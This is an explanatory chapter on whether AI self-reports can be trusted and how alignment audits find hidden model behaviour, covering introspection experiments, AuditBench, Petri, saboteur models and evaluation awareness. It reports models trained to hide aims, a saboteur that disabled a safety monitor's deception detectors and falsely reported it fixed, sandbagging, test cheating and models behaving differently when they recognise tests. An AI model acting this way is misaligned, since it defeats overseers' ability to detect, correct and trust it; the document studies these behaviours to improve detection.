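Some self-reports do contain information. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it afterwards. A model trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. The researchers could check these reports because they had trained the behaviours into the models.

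This is encouraging for someone who wants to ask a model about its general tendencies, but fine-tuning on a single behaviour probably produces a stronger disposition than most that users encounter. Training can also stop a model from reporting its dispositions. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward and had penalised for mentioning those flaws. When asked, the model did not disclose this aim.

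A model can also learn to predict its own answers. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of what they would say in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. It also trained other models to make the same predictions from the same data about the first models' behaviour. The first models did better, which the shared data can't explain. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself adapted too.

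This is consistent with the earlier finding that models have little advantage in predicting their own correctness. Predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it will be correct, because correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The models in *Looking Inward* were trained to predict their own behaviour, so an ordinary assistant may do worse.

A model might predict its answer by partly working it out, without any information about why it would give that answer. A user can usually get better evidence by asking the model the real question several times. A self-prediction is more useful when trying the real task would be slow, expensive or risky.

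### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's description of its current internal state is harder to evaluate, because a convincing description could come entirely from its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) dealt with this by inserting a known concept into the model and asking whether it detected the concept.

He got the pattern for a word by recording Claude's activations when he asked it to talk about that word, then subtracting the average for other words. He told Claude that he might plant a thought in its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern while Claude replied. Claude succeeded only if it identified the concept and reported a planted thought before writing the word. If it had written the word first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

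Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted the thought at the strength and in the layer of the network that worked best. When he planted nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models he tested claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. By the rule for clean runs, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

Lindsey tested whether the planted patterns just made Claude more likely to say yes. He planted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answered no, and it didn't say yes any more often. The pattern could also have made Claude inclined to use the matching word, and claiming to detect a thought gave it an opportunity. He therefore changed the prompt so that Claude would name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing. Claude still detected the planted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

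In this experiment, a correct report is much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose someone plants a concept in half of the trials, and Claude denies noticing anything in 80% of those trials and in all of the others. After a denial, the chance that a concept was planted is still 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44%.

The wording of the question matters too. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time when no concept had been planted and 42% of the time when one had. Only 2 of the 50 replies in the second case suggested that Claude had recognised the concept. A user who gets a yes to such a vague question learns very little.

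Other researchers have found similar results. Mahowald (2026) replicated the test in large open models, which could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be, and they conclude that the ability comes largely from that training. Two versions of a model that started from the same weights could therefore differ in how well they report on themselves.

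### Which information a model can report

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study that may explain why a model can report some of its internal information but not the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

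J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

Here h is the activations at that layer, and h_final is the activations at the last layer, which the model uses to compute its scores for the next token. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h_final, and E is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying J to h and then running the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to use.

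The researchers then split the patterns for various concepts into a part that matched such words and a remainder. The matching part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a pattern's variation, but reports depended heavily on it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers replaced only the matching part with another item's, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, this happened in only 5%.

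A model can also use information that isn't in this reportable form. The researchers had Claude continue passages with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. But in the example they describe, no numbers appeared in the word lists. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65, but didn't change where it broke the line.

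In another test, researchers replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude worked with a Spanish passage. Claude then reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Its report and its writing depended on different internal information, so the report could be wrong while the writing was right.

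These experiments suggest that a question can cause a model to convert information into a form it can report, even if it wasn't using the information in that form before. When a user asks how a model did something, the model may work out its answer in response to the question. This would fit the account Claude gave of 36 + 59, if Claude's two calculations were never in a form it could report.

Some steps of arithmetic do appear in the word lists. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lists in that order. A model might therefore report the intermediate results correctly and still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17.

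Writing out its reasoning can also help a model compute an answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest reportable patterns in Sonnet 4.5, its performance on mathematics problems suffered much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered immediately. The written steps seem to have held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. Such steps can affect the answer even if they leave out another influence on it, such as a hint.

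The method mostly finds concepts that have a one-token name, and some of its word lists make no sense to the researchers. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on reportable information. A user has even less evidence for deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

### Asking about versions, mistakes and tendencies

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. Lindsey points out that a model can accurately say it is a transformer, the usual type of language model, just because it was trained to. It may likewise have learned its name and version in training, or taken them from the system prompt. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can instruct it to give the expensive model's name, so comparing its answers with the genuine model's is a much better test of which model it is.

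A model also can't learn from its training about a server fault that begins after its release. If someone asks why its answers have got worse, it can only guess or repeat what it finds in the conversation or through its tools. When Claude wrote up Vanik's logs, it said it couldn't tell from the inside whether it was thinking deeply.

A model's explanation of a particular mistake can mix real information with invention. In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. If he had planted the concept of bread in its activations before the forced reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for having thought of bread. Planting it after the reply didn't have a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its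 earlier activations, but it made up the reason, because the concept was there only because Lindsey had planted it.

A user can still treat a model's explanation of a mistake as a suggestion and test it by changing only the supposed cause. Better results over repeated trials would support the explanation, but an apology or a promise to be more careful would not.

Questions about tendencies are more promising, because she can check the answers against the model's behaviour. She might ask a model whether it gives way when users contradict it, then contradict twenty of its correct answers and count how many it changes.

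## Auditing models whose hidden behaviour is known

A user can only test a model for habits that have occurred to her, such as giving way when she contradicts it. If she looks for problems and finds none, she doesn't know whether she missed something. Researchers can measure how much investigators miss by training a model to have a concealed habit or aim, then asking people or other language models to find it without telling them what it is. Researchers call this an auditing game.

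### One hidden aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward and to conceal this aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for a team's chance of success runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams couldn't repeat the investigation to narrow the interval, because they now knew the model's aim.

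Language models can repeat the same audit any number of times because each run starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent, a language model that uses tools on its own, that could chat with the target model, search its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

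Four independent runs would have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). If Anthropic pooled more than four, some correct findings probably went unnoticed among the wrong ones. The company had also used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high for a new problem. Anthropic found that the tools for examining activations and searching the training data were key to winning, which suggests an investigator with only a chat window would be at a serious disadvantage.

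### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single planted aim can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, so most users would never see anything odd.

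To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder training, models imitated replies from which the researchers had removed any confession. The stronger training also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models.

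The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own and then made ten guesses, and another model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. In most set-ups it also had one of these:

- Prefilling, which makes the target continue a reply that the investigator has begun.
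- User sampling, which makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion, which makes the target continue plain text outside any conversation.
- "Scaffolded" versions of these three, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.
- White-box tools, which turn the target's activations into words or change them to steer its answers.
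- Conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had already held with the target.

The table gives the share of runs in which the investigator found the behaviour:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
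| Steering the target towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Success is fairly easy with ten guesses. An agent that always included flattery, deference to users and self-promotion among its guesses would be right about 3 of the 14 behaviours (21%) without testing anything. This doesn't affect the comparison between tools, because the investigator had ten guesses with each, but it makes 35.5% less impressive.

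White-box tools helped only with some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered this average because it made models confess to faults they didn't have; the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

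### Why the two results differ

The success of Anthropic's agents in the 2025 game had depended on looking inside the model and searching its training data. In AuditBench, the best tools used only inputs and outputs. One reason may be that text completion can partly replace a search of the training data, since a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues plain text.

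The results fit this. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations. So the training material may have been the best evidence in both studies, whether the investigator searched it directly or got the model to repeat it.

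The investigator also made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the tests, and a white-box tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't find the cheating. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have followed up the clue, so AuditBench measures how much the tools helped this investigator, and they might help a better one more.

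Ordinary users also don't have access to every black-box tool. Some services don't allow prefilling, and a normal chat window doesn't offer user sampling or text completion. Someone with only a chat window is in the same position as the agent with no extra tools, which failed in almost two thirds of runs.

### How automated auditors work

Developers already use automated auditors on models with no planted behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains the procedure:

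1. A researcher writes a short instruction for each scenario. In one, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them through a drip.
2. The auditor, a language model, writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge, also a language model, picks out the important passages and then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
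4. The researcher reads the conversations with the highest scores.

Both the auditor and the judge make mistakes. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking. As a judge, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misbehaviour than other judges did, though its scores for other companies' models were mostly similar to theirs. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its own role with the target's in about 10% of conversations.

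Measuring how often an audit misses a problem requires planted behaviours, so these figures don't show it. An earlier Anthropic agent that worked in a similar way found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to review the many conversations it produced. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. They used system prompts to give models ten quirks, and the scores clearly separated the altered model from the original for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, because the original model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

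In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations (95% interval roughly 0.75 to 0.92). The correlation would probably be somewhat lower on new conversations, because Opus 4.1 was the best of eleven judges on these 40 and the researchers had refined their instructions by studying its mistakes.

### Finding three saboteurs

In January 2026 Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release model audit, including the person who reads the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. Two other versions had no such training. When one of the three saboteurs had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that detect deception return nothing, then reported that the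 monitor was fixed.

Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs.

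Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The judge had nearly always flagged the individual conversations that showed sabotage, but these had little effect on the averages. For example, if open sabotage raises the scores of 20 out of 2,000 conversations from 2 to 10, the average rises by only 0.08 points, which is easy to miss when the model also misbehaves in many minor ways.

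A single conversation is weak evidence about a model's usual quality, but if the model states a plan to sabotage its developer, that is a good reason to investigate, even if the other 1,999 conversations are harmless. The investigator still has to check that the conversation means what it seems to. For example, a version that hadn't been trained to sabotage gave a clearly false report in one conversation while acting as a monitor, but Bowman couldn't find any other clear examples of it sabotaging.

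The sabotaging models were easier to catch than a careful saboteur would be, because they had not been trained to hide from auditors and they also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company.

### Whether black-box access is enough

The choice of tools matters outside research too, because governments increasingly want independent audits of AI systems, and developers decide what the auditors may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need white-box access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

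One argument against relying only on black-box audits is that no one can try every input, so auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a failure that occurs only on unusual ones. If one test conversation in 100,000 would trigger a fault, an audit of 2,100 random conversations has a 98% chance of missing it. An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can search for such inputs more efficiently. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal.

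Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. A chat service may refuse a dangerous request because the model declines or because a filter blocks its answer. The difference matters if someone later obtains the model without the filter. Finally, a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

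Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code is also a weak comparison, since a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data.

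*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access. It argues that auditors can easily query a system repeatedly, that the same methods work whatever is inside it, and that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. It concludes that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, and discusses when more is necessary. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The claim about faithfulness assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use.

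AuditBench's black-box tools beat its white-box ones, but the white-box tools only read or steered activations. The investigator couldn't fine-tune the target or read its training data, which are two of the main kinds of access Casper and colleagues ask for, so the result is only a limited reply to them. AuditBench does show that access to a model's internals is of little use without good ways to interpret them.

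Results also depend on what the model hides. *AuditBench* cites a game in which models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and reports that black-box access was not enough to identify them. From its outputs alone, a model that won't solve a problem looks the same as one that can't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the game's limits, which include using only ten models and one team of investigators. It also warns that a method that works once people know which models are sandbagging might not have let them identify those models beforehand.

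Developers often object that white-box access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, which would take almost no effort. Readers need this information because a failure to find hidden aims is much weaker evidence if the auditor used a chat window than if they searched the training data.

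### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Auditing games are useful only if finding a planted behaviour is similar to finding one that arises in ordinary training. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural tendency may be spread more widely. Each of their models also had one clear behaviour that someone had written down in a sentence, while OpenAI's goblins were an unintended result of a reward for playfulness.

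Natural behaviours can also be easier to find. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, while the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people so openly that users complained at once. Difficulty seems to depend heavily on the details of training. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an unintended problem, so neither figure can be used as the detection rate for a real audit.

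*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks on models with planted behaviours. It argues that such a model should reliably show the behaviour and otherwise remain as capable as the original. It also considers whether the model's written reasoning and activations still look natural. Earlier studies mostly didn't report such checks. For Marks and colleagues' model, the paper lists a measurement of the planted behaviour but none of general chat ability or of how natural the activations were. If planting a behaviour makes a model unusual in other ways, investigators may find the behaviour by noticing those other changes.

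A real auditor also has no known answer to check guesses against. AuditBench counts a run as a success if one guess in ten is right, and doesn't penalise the other nine. Some of those nine may also be correct, because Llama already had other behaviours before the researchers trained it. A real auditor with ten suspicions has to investigate them all without knowing whether any is true.

The best evidence that the methods work beyond test models is that they have also found behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its earlier agent found some of the behaviours described in its assessment of Claude 4, including one the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The share of such behaviours that these agents miss remains unknown.

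### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can affect all these methods and make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its misbehaviour rate in real situations will be about 9.6%.

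Petri's early conversations contained many clues that they weren't real. The auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some messages were dated before the target's training data ended, so they couldn't have come from a live conversation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced the clues that a scenario is a test by rewriting the scenarios and adding a classifier that rejects implausible messages. Evaluation awareness fell by a median of 47.3% across Claude models. This is a relative fall, so a model that had recognised 40% of tests would still recognise about 21%. The measure counts only cases in which the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model might recognise a test without saying so, just as its written reasoning can leave out a hint that changed its answer.

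*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell programming audits from real use. The model was shown pairs of conversations, one of each kind, and asked to pick out the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, it would be wrong half the time. With the standard version of Petri, it was wrong in only 4.6% of pairs. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tools and code.

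Some scenarios looked like tests no matter how realistic the details were. In one, the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even after the researchers rewrote the scenario and added real materials, the audit passed as real in only 19.3% of pairs. Auditors can't remove the unusual part of such a scenario, because that is the part they want to test.

Comparing realistic and unrealistic tests can show whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the invented example above, halving the share of tests that the model recognises would raise the measured rate of misbehaviour from 1.9% to about 6%. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks as the audits became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring about cheating on such tasks by that model. But the most realistic audits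 were still recognisable about two thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

White-box access doesn't remove the problem, because activations recorded during a test only show what the model does during a test. Records of real use partly avoid it, but models can also mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, in about 1% of cases the models wrote that they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes labelled records of ordinary programming work as evaluations, with high confidence.
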